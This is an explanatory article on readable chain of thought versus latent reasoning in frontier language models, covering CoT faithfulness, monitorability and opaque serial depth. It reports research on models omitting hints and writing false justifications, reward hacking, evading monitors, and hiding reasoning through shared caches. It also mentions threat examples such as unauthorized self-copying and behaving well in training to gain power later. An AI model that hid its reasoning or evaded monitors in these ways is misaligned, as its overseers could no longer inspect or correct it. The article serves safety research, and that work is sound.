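# Readable chain of thought versus latent reasoning: what frontier AI developers choose, and why

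## What do "readable" and "latent" reasoning mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Since about 2024, the strongest LLMs have written long working notes, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Most of the CoT is in ordinary language, so a person or a second AI model can read it and look for mistakes, cheating or harmful plans. In latent reasoning, the model instead works through the steps in its internal activations, which are lists of numbers, without writing anything down. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have to choose how much of each kind of reasoning to build in, which affects what their models can do and how well anyone can supervise them.

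### From a single pass to a chain of thought

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. As *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes, a transformer first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a second vector that marks the token's position, and sends the result through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. This process, from input to one new token, is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to its input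 and runs again.

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can work through in one pass when each step depends on the one before. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with many swaps and asks the model for the final order. With enough swaps, the model has too few layers to track them all in a single pass. But if it writes down the order after each swap, it can start each new pass from the last order it wrote and work out only one more swap.

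Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a CoT, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. With T written steps, and vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. They also trained transformers on several serial tasks, including the composition of permutations, which is a formal version of the cup problem. Models without a CoT failed or needed many layers, while fairly shallow models with one succeeded. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the number of steps matters too. Your model gains little power if the number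 grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the input length. These proofs concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may not find.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which greatly improved their performance on long addition and on predicting what a computer program does. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then showed that a large enough model can do this without special training if the prompt contains worked examples. They used eight. One test question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given a standard prompt, but with worked examples it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9,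 and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models but did not help small ones.

One of their control experiments helps explain why. When the prompt led the model to write a row of dots instead of the working, it scored about the same as it had with no working. This is plausibly because a dot carries no intermediate result into the next pass, so the dots give the model more computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

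Today's reasoning models get their habits from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the CoT became the norm once RL rewarded correct answers, because this encouraged models to develop their own effective chains of thought. In the plain form of this training, the CoT matters only insofar as it leads to a right answer. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to make its CoT look respectable, which helps anyone trying to catch misconduct, but it also gives the model no incentive to keep the CoT in clear English.

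### Latent reasoning and neuralese

Zhu and colleagues reduce the difference between written and latent reasoning to a pair of formulas. When a model reasons in text, each step ends in a decoding operation:

yₜ₊₁ = Decode(Transform(xₜ, Sₜ))

Here xₜ is the current activation, Sₜ is the stored context from earlier steps and yₜ₊₁ is the next token. Latent reasoning leaves the decoding out:

zₜ₊₁ = Transform(zₜ, Sₜ)

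The "thought" zₜ stays a vector from one step to the next instead of being decoded into a word. Decoding discards a lot of information, and Quanta Magazine (2025) compares it to digitizing a photograph, which always loses some of the original's definition. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers holds 40,960 bits. These figures measure storage capacity, not how much of it a model would use.

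Extended latent reasoning of this kind is informally called neuralese. The word goes back at least to *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), where it meant the messages that cooperating AI agents send each other. In one example, two simulated cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. They coordinated by exchanging vectors, using a protocol that emerged in training and that no human had designed. The researchers tried to translate these messages by treating a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if they led a listener to the same belief about the world. This worked in small games where the researchers knew every possible state of the world, unlike in an open-ended research or coding task. The word now refers to a model's private reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains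 it as reasoning that AI systems do "in their heads", in a form humans cannot reliably understand or monitor.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A written CoT may not be informative. Legibility is how well a reader can understand the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0, for gibberish or text in the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A CoT can score 4 even if the reasoning is muddled or has little to do with the final answer. The researchers separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same output. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage on hard problems that they had solved.

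Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation in full. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways it can fail. A model may reach an answer first and write the justification afterwards. It may need the extra forward passes that writing provides, even though the words reflect little of the computation in those passes. It may also encode information in its word choice that an ordinary reader would miss.

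A model's written reasoning can be clear and still omit what determined its answer. For example, a model that would otherwise choose A on a multiple-choice question might choose C after reading that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, then argue for C on its merits without mentioning the professor. In an April 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two models similar hints and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Both models date from early 2025 and their developers have since replaced them several times, so we can't infer the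 rates for current systems from these percentages.

Researchers dispute whether such an omission proves unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a computation spread over many layers has to leave things out, so a missing hint may only show that the text is incomplete. They ran hint tests on three small open models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard. They then took many samples per question, reasoning that a merely incomplete account would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than half the time. More samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. The objection is therefore much stronger for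 hints that a model readily acknowledges than for those it leaves out. Under either explanation, someone reading the text to find out whether the hint mattered won't find it mentioned.

That reader's concern is monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as an intent to cheat, from what the observer can see. It depends on the observer as much as on the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's written analysis of its security flaws, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury still recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the earlier human labels. The samples are small and the task was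 to spot technical errors, not bad intentions, but the failure was the jury's and doesn't show whether the analyses were faithful. Monitorability also depends on access. Some developers show outsiders a summary instead of the raw CoT, and a summary can omit the hesitations and self-corrections that a monitor would want to see.

### Why reading the chain of thought might work, and why it might stop

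The best-known argument for relying on the CoT comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper whose 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several independent organizations. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass. To send a late layer's result back to an early layer for further work, the model has to write a token and read it in again. The CoT thus serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through it. Models also learn to use words much as people do, because their initial training is on human writing. The paper therefore claims that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must put some of its reasoning into text, and that by default humans can understand that text.

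Korbak and colleagues called this the necessity to think out loud. They also described a propensity to do so, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This propensity has helped monitoring, since models that exploited flaws in a test have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their CoT. But it is a less reliable basis for monitoring than necessity, because a model could lose the propensity without losing any ability. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from each.

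Even when a task requires a model to write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part may stay in the activations. Some dangerous actions may take little reasoning. And as models become able to do more within a forward pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

Whether developers can monitor the CoT also depends on how they train and build their models. More RL on final answers could pull the text away from readable English. Training the CoT directly, to make it shorter or less offensive, may make it reflect the model's decisions less well. Training the answer to please people can unintentionally make the reasoning more pleasing too, because the same weights often produce both. A new architecture could remove the need for text. The paper therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or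 release a model. It did not ask them to preserve the CoT in all circumstances, reasoning that some direct training of the CoT might make models safer.

No model reasons entirely in readable text. Every token comes out of a full pass of activations that nobody reads, and Zhu and colleagues point out that LLMs already do most of their processing there. Davies and Bearman therefore describe a spectrum. Models towards one end need text for anything beyond what a single pass can do. Designs towards the other end would drop the CoT entirely, though no developer has confirmed using one in a frontier model. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token, fall in between, and press reports in September 2026 described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them. Developers are therefore choosing their model's opaque serial depth, which is how long a chain of computation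 it can complete before anything has to appear in readable text.

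## How does latent reasoning work, and how much of it goes unseen?

A model that reasons in latent space has to carry unfinished work forward without writing it down. Researchers have tried two main approaches. In one, the model takes its final activations as its next input, in place of a token. In the other, it runs some of its layers several times before choosing a token. Both let the model do more unseen work, but feeding activations back also lets that work continue for as long as the reasoning does, which repeating layers normally does not.

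### Feeding the hidden state back

A transformer normally chooses each token from its last hidden state, the vector that its last layer outputs. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", a design that skips this choice for part of the reasoning. The model switches between a language mode, in which it writes tokens as usual, and a latent mode, in which the last hidden state goes straight back to the first layer as the next input. Each latent step is a full pass through the model. After some number of these steps, the model returns to language mode and writes its answer.

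An ordinary model can't do this without further training, because it has only ever received tokens as input. Training it is also difficult because nobody can write down the correct vector for an intermediate thought. Hao and colleagues started from written chains of thought and gradually removed the text. In the earlier problem about the cafeteria's apples, the model would first learn to write both lines of working. In the next stage, one continuous thought would replace the first line, 23 − 20 = 3, but the model would still write 3 + 6 = 9. The stage after that would remove the second line too, leaving only the answer in text.

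At every stage, training scores only the text that remains. If the model gets that text wrong, the correction passes back through the vector and adjusts the weights that produced it. The vector therefore only needs to help the model predict what comes next, and doesn't have to be a compressed copy of the sentence it replaced. A continuous thought may still have a meaning that someone could put into English, but the training doesn't require it to.

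In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind draw the model as a grid with one column per token and the layers stacked from bottom to top. In an ordinary transformer, attention at each layer reads vectors that the same layer stored for earlier tokens in the key-value (KV) cache. Information can thus move right, to later tokens, and up, to later layers, but only a token can carry it back down to the bottom of the next column.

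Coconut keeps the cache and feeds the final layer's output back in as the next input, without converting it to a token. Each thought after the first can start from the finished result of the one before it, for as many steps as the model takes.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer leaves the token in place and does more work before choosing it. The best-documented example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built and trained from scratch. They divided its layers into three groups. The first, the "prelude", turns the input tokens into vectors, which we can call e. The middle group, or core block, takes e together with a current state s and produces a new state. It does this r times:

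sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

The last group, the "coda", turns the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The state starts as random noise, and the core block receives e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and uses the data at each one. If the data came in only at the start, the result would depend on the initial guess. Supplying e on every loop and starting from random noise makes the block more likely to settle on the same result from any starting state.

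During training, the number of loops varied at random, usually below the average of 32 but occasionally far above it. The model therefore learned to work with many loop counts, and whoever runs it can choose one. At 32 loops, each token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers.

Once the model has chosen a token, it starts the next one from fresh noise instead of carrying over the looping state. Geiping and colleagues describe the model as recurrent in depth rather than in time. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, makes the same point about looped transformers in general, that nothing passes between token positions beyond what passes in an ordinary transformer. If each loop keeps its own cache, the third loop on a new token reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens. Looping four times makes every column of the grid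 about four times taller, while writing more text only adds columns.

That bound can fail if the loops share a cache. Storing a separate set of vectors for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed number of slots that later loops overwrite. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, LessWrong forum user MBaert (2026) considers a model that runs ten loops but has only five slots. The sixth loop on a token overwrites what the first loop stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth. Information has moved down the grid without becoming a word, and each new token carries it five loops further. The visible text could be filler while the real reasoning ran through the cache.

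Geiping and colleagues noted that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. A path in the grid doesn't prove that a model has learned to reason along it, and MBaert does not show that any frontier model stores its cache this way. Still, an outsider can't tell from the number of loops per token how far the unseen reasoning goes unless the developer also explains how the cache works.

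### Measuring the unseen part

Opaque serial depth, a measure formalized by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, quantifies these differences. The values below are in layers, for a 100-layer model.

| Design | Longest unseen path | Effect of reasoning for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 layers | None |
| All layers run four times per token, with a separate cache for each loop | About 400 layers | None |
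| Last hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | About 100,000 layers | Each step adds 100 layers |

In the ordinary model, the longest unseen path stays at 100 layers even if the model writes a million words. The path can start at any earlier token and pass to later ones through the cache, but it only moves up through the layers, so after 100 layers it has to end in a token. MBaert's ten loops and five slots would remove this limit. If each loop ran all 100 layers, each token could add about 500 layers to the path.

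Layers are a rough unit, because some architectures fit much more work into a layer than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory. Imagine breaking a whole network down into gates that each perform one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of this circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Since many circuits can compute the same function f, the depth of the function is that of the shallowest one:

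Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

The circuits must also be no larger than a polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Otherwise, any model could be replaced with a table of every possible input and its output, which would be fairly shallow but too large to build. *Opaque* serial depth is the depth of the longest stretch of computation between consecutive points at which the computation becomes readable.

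Parallel work adds little depth under this definition. Adding 1,152 numbers takes only 11 rounds, because the gates can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper bound on the depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8. If the model instead fed its hidden state back and nobody could read those states, the unseen depth would be the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps.

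A classic recurrent network falls in between. Within each layer, it passes a running state from one token to the next. Its unseen paths get longer with every token but can't return to a lower layer, so their maximum length grows with the sum of the layers and tokens rather than their product. This limit disappears if a model has a memory of stored activations that it can read, work on and write back across many conversations, because each stored item may build on earlier ones indefinitely.

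A bigger model isn't necessarily deeper either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator that gave a depth of 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, but only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion. A mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token.

All of these results depend on which points count as readable. At Redwood Research, an organization that studies AI safety, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule that anyone can apply before a model is trained. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

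- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, through its initial training.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data, for instance as a code for its own activations.

Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". Coconut fails the second condition, as do designs that reason in made-up symbols, even if they emit them one at a time like words, and designs that feed back a blend of several words' vectors. The definition also excludes any bottleneck through which training corrections flow. In an ordinary model, choosing a token blocks those corrections, so training can't directly reshape a word into whatever vector is most useful to later layers.

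The rule still counts a model's CoT tokens as readable if ordinary reinforcement learning turns them into gibberish, so the model's NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to know the depth before paying for a training run. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

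For a standard transformer, they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂d⌉ + ⌈log₂S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the model's vectors and S the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 82 gates per layer and 8,200 in total. Four loops would raise the total to about 32,800, and 1,000 latent steps would raise it to about 8.2 million.

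Depth figures based on different definitions aren't comparable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for a small Gemma model, while an earlier version of the work on Redwood Research's blog gave 1,954 for the same model, because Redwood's gates can do more in a single step. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

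Depth has risen slowly so far. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written CoT that had a depth above 17,000. The earlier version estimates that depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer could double depth at once by running every layer twice.

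### How low would the limit have to be?

Depth matters for monitoring because some harmful projects take a lot of consecutive thought. Redwood's examples include secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model and behaving well in training to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but to develop one it probably has to try an idea, find the flaw and revise it. If the depth were low enough, the model would have to do that work in the CoT.

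The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed an early numerical threshold in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* A model counts as "primarily using text" if it has no path of more than 100,000 serial operations that doesn't pass through words or pieces of words. The text has to make sense to some human readers but doesn't have to be faithful. Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, at about four per layer. A pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400 of these operations, so a model of that depth could make 250 passes in a row without writing a word and still qualify. Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a human brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds.

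By this count, a pass of the 100-layer model also takes about 400 operations. Four loops take 1,600, far below Roger's threshold, while 1,000 latent steps take 400,000, well above it. The threshold easily separates Coconut from ordinary transformers, but a model with 200 loops would still fall below it. Roger wrote it to settle a forecasting question about what kind of AI would arrive first, and didn't present it as a level below which monitoring works.

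Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects to this kind of reassurance. In a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he imagines a developer arguing that a looped model is safe because it emits a word every so often and does only low-depth computation in between. The circuit complexity experts he had consulted about such arguments so far agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred operations.

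The theory behind the measure gives his objection some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size can't solve certain problems, including planning when actions have uncertain results. But the base-2 logarithm of a million is only 20, and even a small Gemma model has a depth bound in the thousands. The comparison is loose, because these results concern inputs that grow without limit. They don't establish that a real model is too shallow to plan when the problem is of modest size.

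The essay also cites some experimental evidence from a study of no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing any reasoning. The researchers measured this as the length of task a model completes half the time, and estimated that 1.3 times as many layers would double that length. If so, a model with twice the layers could handle tasks about six times as long. The essay's author, who worked on the study, cautions that the experiments behind the estimate had several confounding factors.

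The essay also cites a separate rough calculation by Joey Yudelson, who estimated that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on the SHADE-Arena benchmark. The essay itself guesses that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could not work out a reliable way to hide its actions, but that one ten or twenty times as deep might.

These guesses rest on uncertain estimates, and they concern extra layers, which may help a model more than extra loops. But they all put the worrying range at a small multiple of today's depth, far below 250 passes. Irving's objection to a generous absolute limit therefore seems right. It is weaker against using depth to compare models, since a thousand passes is still far more than two, wherever the danger begins.

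### What depth leaves out

A depth figure measures the longest chain of steps and leaves out work done in parallel. An ordinary transformer reading a long document performs an enormous amount of unseen computation, but most of it runs in parallel and adds nothing to the depth. Connecting many models widens this gap between depth and total unseen computation. If a thousand copies of a latent-reasoning model exchanged activations instead of messages, they could do about a thousand times as much unseen work as one copy, with little or no change in the longest chain. Redwood Research suggests tracking the total computation done without readable text as a second measure. Its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* also calls depth an incomplete proxy for this sort of hidden communication, and names no-CoT capability as an additional or alternative measure.

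The number can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a much greater NLS depth than its 61 layers would suggest. Each layer performs two long normalization routines, and each routine adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 steps. But a routine handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it couldn't plausibly be used for hidden planning. Redwood treats this as a flaw in the definition. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case because its attention mechanism adds real serial computation, though Redwood thinks this added depth is probably less concerning than the same depth from stacked layers.

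Even when calculated well, a model's depth is only an upper limit, and two models with the same limit can differ greatly in how much they have learned to do within it. Developers can train a model to work out several steps of its CoT in a single pass, which shortens the text and hides those steps without adding depth. MBaert's tests of arithmetic without written reasoning may show such a difference in skill. GPT-6 Astra succeeded half the time on problems about seven times as long as those GPT-4 could manage, even though OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict a result by statistical shortcuts. On new versions of the problems designed to defeat the most obvious shortcuts, Astra still beat the other models by a factor of about three. The tests can't show whether Astra makes better use of similar depth or OpenAI's figure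 leaves out a path through the cache.

Redwood favours directly measuring what a model can do without a chain of thought, but this is only possible once the model exists. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. If they try too little, they can miss an ability, including one the model is concealing, while heavy extra training may create an ability the model didn't have.

### Are loops worse than layers?

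Some commentators have argued that how hard a model is to monitor depends only on its total depth. On this view, which the essay on Astra attributes to a commentator called thebes, a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, because both go through 64 unseen layers before they have to produce a token. Sheffield and colleagues similarly observe that two runs through 60 layers could give about the same depth as one run through 120.

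At equal depth, the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because it has to use the same 32 layers twice, which limits what it can compute. In a 64-layer model, every layer has its own weights and can do something different. The essay quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice helps about as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters, whereas adding a second block with its own weights would double the parameters. The estimate is second-hand and measures general performance, so it doesn't directly show how well a model could plan in secret. The effect of looping might also depend on the task. A repeated block could do well at tracking shuffled cups, which takes the same operation many times, while separate layers might help more with a task that needs a different kind of knowledge at each step.

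So the claim holds for two finished models with fixed settings, provided that the looped one keeps a separate cache for each loop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, worried instead that the settings may not stay fixed. He described the number of loops as a possible "dial" that a developer could set low at release and turn up later. Adding loops only reruns the existing weights, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model requires training new ones. A deeper model is also slower and more expensive to train from the start. Going from two loops to 20 would lengthen a 32-layer model's unseen path from 64 layers to 640 without adding parameters.

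Being able to change the number of loops only matters if extra loops improve the model. They can, as with Huginn, which could use 64 loops after training even though it rarely ran that many during training. Its designers had prepared it for this by varying the number of loops in training. It is less clear whether extra loops would help a model that always ran two in training. According to the essay's summary of the research literature, some looped models became unpredictable beyond the loop count they had trained on, and the largest recent ones use only two to four loops. However, an AI model wrote that summary, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers.

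Greenblatt therefore asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a little more training. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction in their measure. They consider the greatest depth that a developer uses in practice most important, but they would also want to know the greatest depth at which the model could easily run and still perform well. These two depths are nearly the same for an ordinary transformer but may differ greatly for a looped one, and an outsider who sees only the model's text cannot tell whether they do.

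## What would a developer gain from latent reasoning?

Researchers who build latent-reasoning models hope the models will carry more information from one step to the next, generate fewer tokens, and perform better for their number of parameters. Experiments partly support each hope, but mostly in small models. The best-tested gain is modest. Running some layers twice can reduce a developer's training compute by about 7% to 18%.

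### More information per step

A vector can store far more than a token, and the gap widens as vectors get longer. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and works with vectors of 12,288 numbers, using 16 bits for each number. Picking one item from a list of N conveys at most log₂N bits, so the most that one step can pass on is:

- log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits as a token
- 12,288 × 16 = 196,608 bits as a vector

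The vector has room for about 11,000 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits, so they don't measure how much useful working a vector actually holds. A token would carry 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 possible tokens were equally likely, and a word that a reader had an even chance of guessing carries one bit. A vector would reach its limit only if every bit meant something different and later layers could tell all the possible vectors apart. A tiny change to one number may have no effect on what the model does next, and many of the numbers may repeat information in others. The model also has to learn what to put in the vector and how to read it.

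The comparison also exaggerates how much information an ordinary transformer loses by writing a word. The model can still read earlier vectors through the KV cache when it processes later tokens, so only results that need to go back to the first layer have to fit into tokens, and many of those are short. Matching the capacity of one vector would take about 11,000 tokens, but "23 − 20 = 3" needs only a few.

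A vector might still keep several options open, which a single word can't easily do. Hao and colleagues looked for this in Coconut, the design that feeds its last hidden state back as the next input. They used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they had created. Each puzzle gives a web of made-up facts of the form "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find a path through them from a starting point to the right conclusion.

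In one puzzle, four paths led away from the starting point, "Alex". When the researchers switched the model back to text after one continuous thought, it gave the highest probability, 33%, to a step called "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which was on a different path. A model that had written "lempus" first would have had to detect the mistake and go back. Hao and colleagues compare the model's latent reasoning to a breadth-first search, which explores several paths together before settling on one.

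### Fewer tokens

The best-known evidence that latent reasoning can shorten a model's output comes from Coconut, which a team at Meta published in December 2024. Hao and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with and without written reasoning. They also trained Coconut and two comparison versions on the same gradual schedule. One comparison version had blank "pause" tokens in place of Coconut's vectors, and the other had nothing in their place.

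| Version of GPT-2 | Accuracy on ProsQA | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Pause tokens in place of the thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Trained on answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and used an average of 14.2 tokens instead of 49.4, counting each of its six continuous thoughts as a token. But the version with pause tokens did almost as well, though a pause token carries no intermediate result. An earlier method, which also removes the written steps gradually but puts nothing in their place, scored 98.2%, slightly better than Coconut. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to have come from the training schedule rather than the information in the vectors. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity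 may not have limited the models on these puzzles.

The vectors helped more on GSM8K, the benchmark of mathematical word problems, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens. Written reasoning scored almost 9 points higher than Coconut, but it used 25.0 tokens on average, about three times as many as Coconut's 8.2. Coconut therefore shortened the reasoning but lost some accuracy on this test. Accuracy fell faster when Hao and colleagues instead trained models to skip some of the written steps.

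A continuous thought takes one forward pass, as a token does, so Coconut's shorter chains also need less computation. Shorter chains don't always save computation in looped models, because each token takes more computation. A model that runs all its layers four times per token saves computation only if it writes less than about a quarter as much text as it would without looping.

Feeding back the hidden state can also shorten reasoning without replacing the text. In a September 2026 article on looped transformers, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the "full-bandwidth transformer", which combines each new token with the final hidden state from the token before it. With this feedback, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to the MATH500 problems and was at least as accurate as without it. But the effect disappeared after the researchers trained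 the model to follow instructions, as developers do with nearly every model they release. The researchers also didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the solutions as much.

### More performance from the same parameters

A looped model reuses its weights, so it can do more computation without needing more memory to store them. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained with an average of 32 loops. According to Raschka, its scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stopped improving much after about eight loops, but its scores in mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

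Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn improves up to a computational load equivalent to 50 billion parameters. That figure measures the amount of calculation, not the quality of the answers. About 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the block that repeats, so 32 loops take as much calculation as running 48 billion parameters once, and the remaining 2 billion run once. Huginn is still a weak model. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, a 2026 paper that found a way to run it several times faster, left out two harder benchmarks because Huginn scored near chance on them.

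Huginn's loops did not replace written reasoning either. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested the model on GSM8K with its written reasoning suppressed and with many different loop counts. Adding loops never brought its accuracy close to the 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on the measure, that it reached with written reasoning. The researchers also looked inside the model for signs of step-by-step calculation and found little evidence of it, though they couldn't rule it out.

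Ouro, a later pair of looped models, came much closer to useful performance. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and settled on four loops. They claim that these models match ordinary ones with two to three times as many parameters. The larger Ouro model beat Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open model about three times its size, on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (55.7% against 53.7%), and MATH500 (90.9% against 62.3%). It scored lower on some others, including GSM8K (81.6% against 83.1%) and HumanEval, a programming test (78.7% against 84.8%).

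The results were also mixed once both models had learned to write long chains of thought. Ouro scored slightly higher on a set of olympiad problems, but it solved only 50.3% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition on the first attempt, while Qwen3-8B solved 66.7%. The two teams used different training data, so it is hard to tell how much looping contributed to any of these differences. The 28-point lead on MATH500 may be partly due to the worked solutions included late in Ouro's training.

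In more controlled experiments, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping did not help a model store more facts. The looped models were better at combining facts, for example to answer a question that required several in sequence. If the storage result holds more widely, a developer can't use loops to replace the parameters a model needs for knowledge.

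### What looping is worth at equal cost

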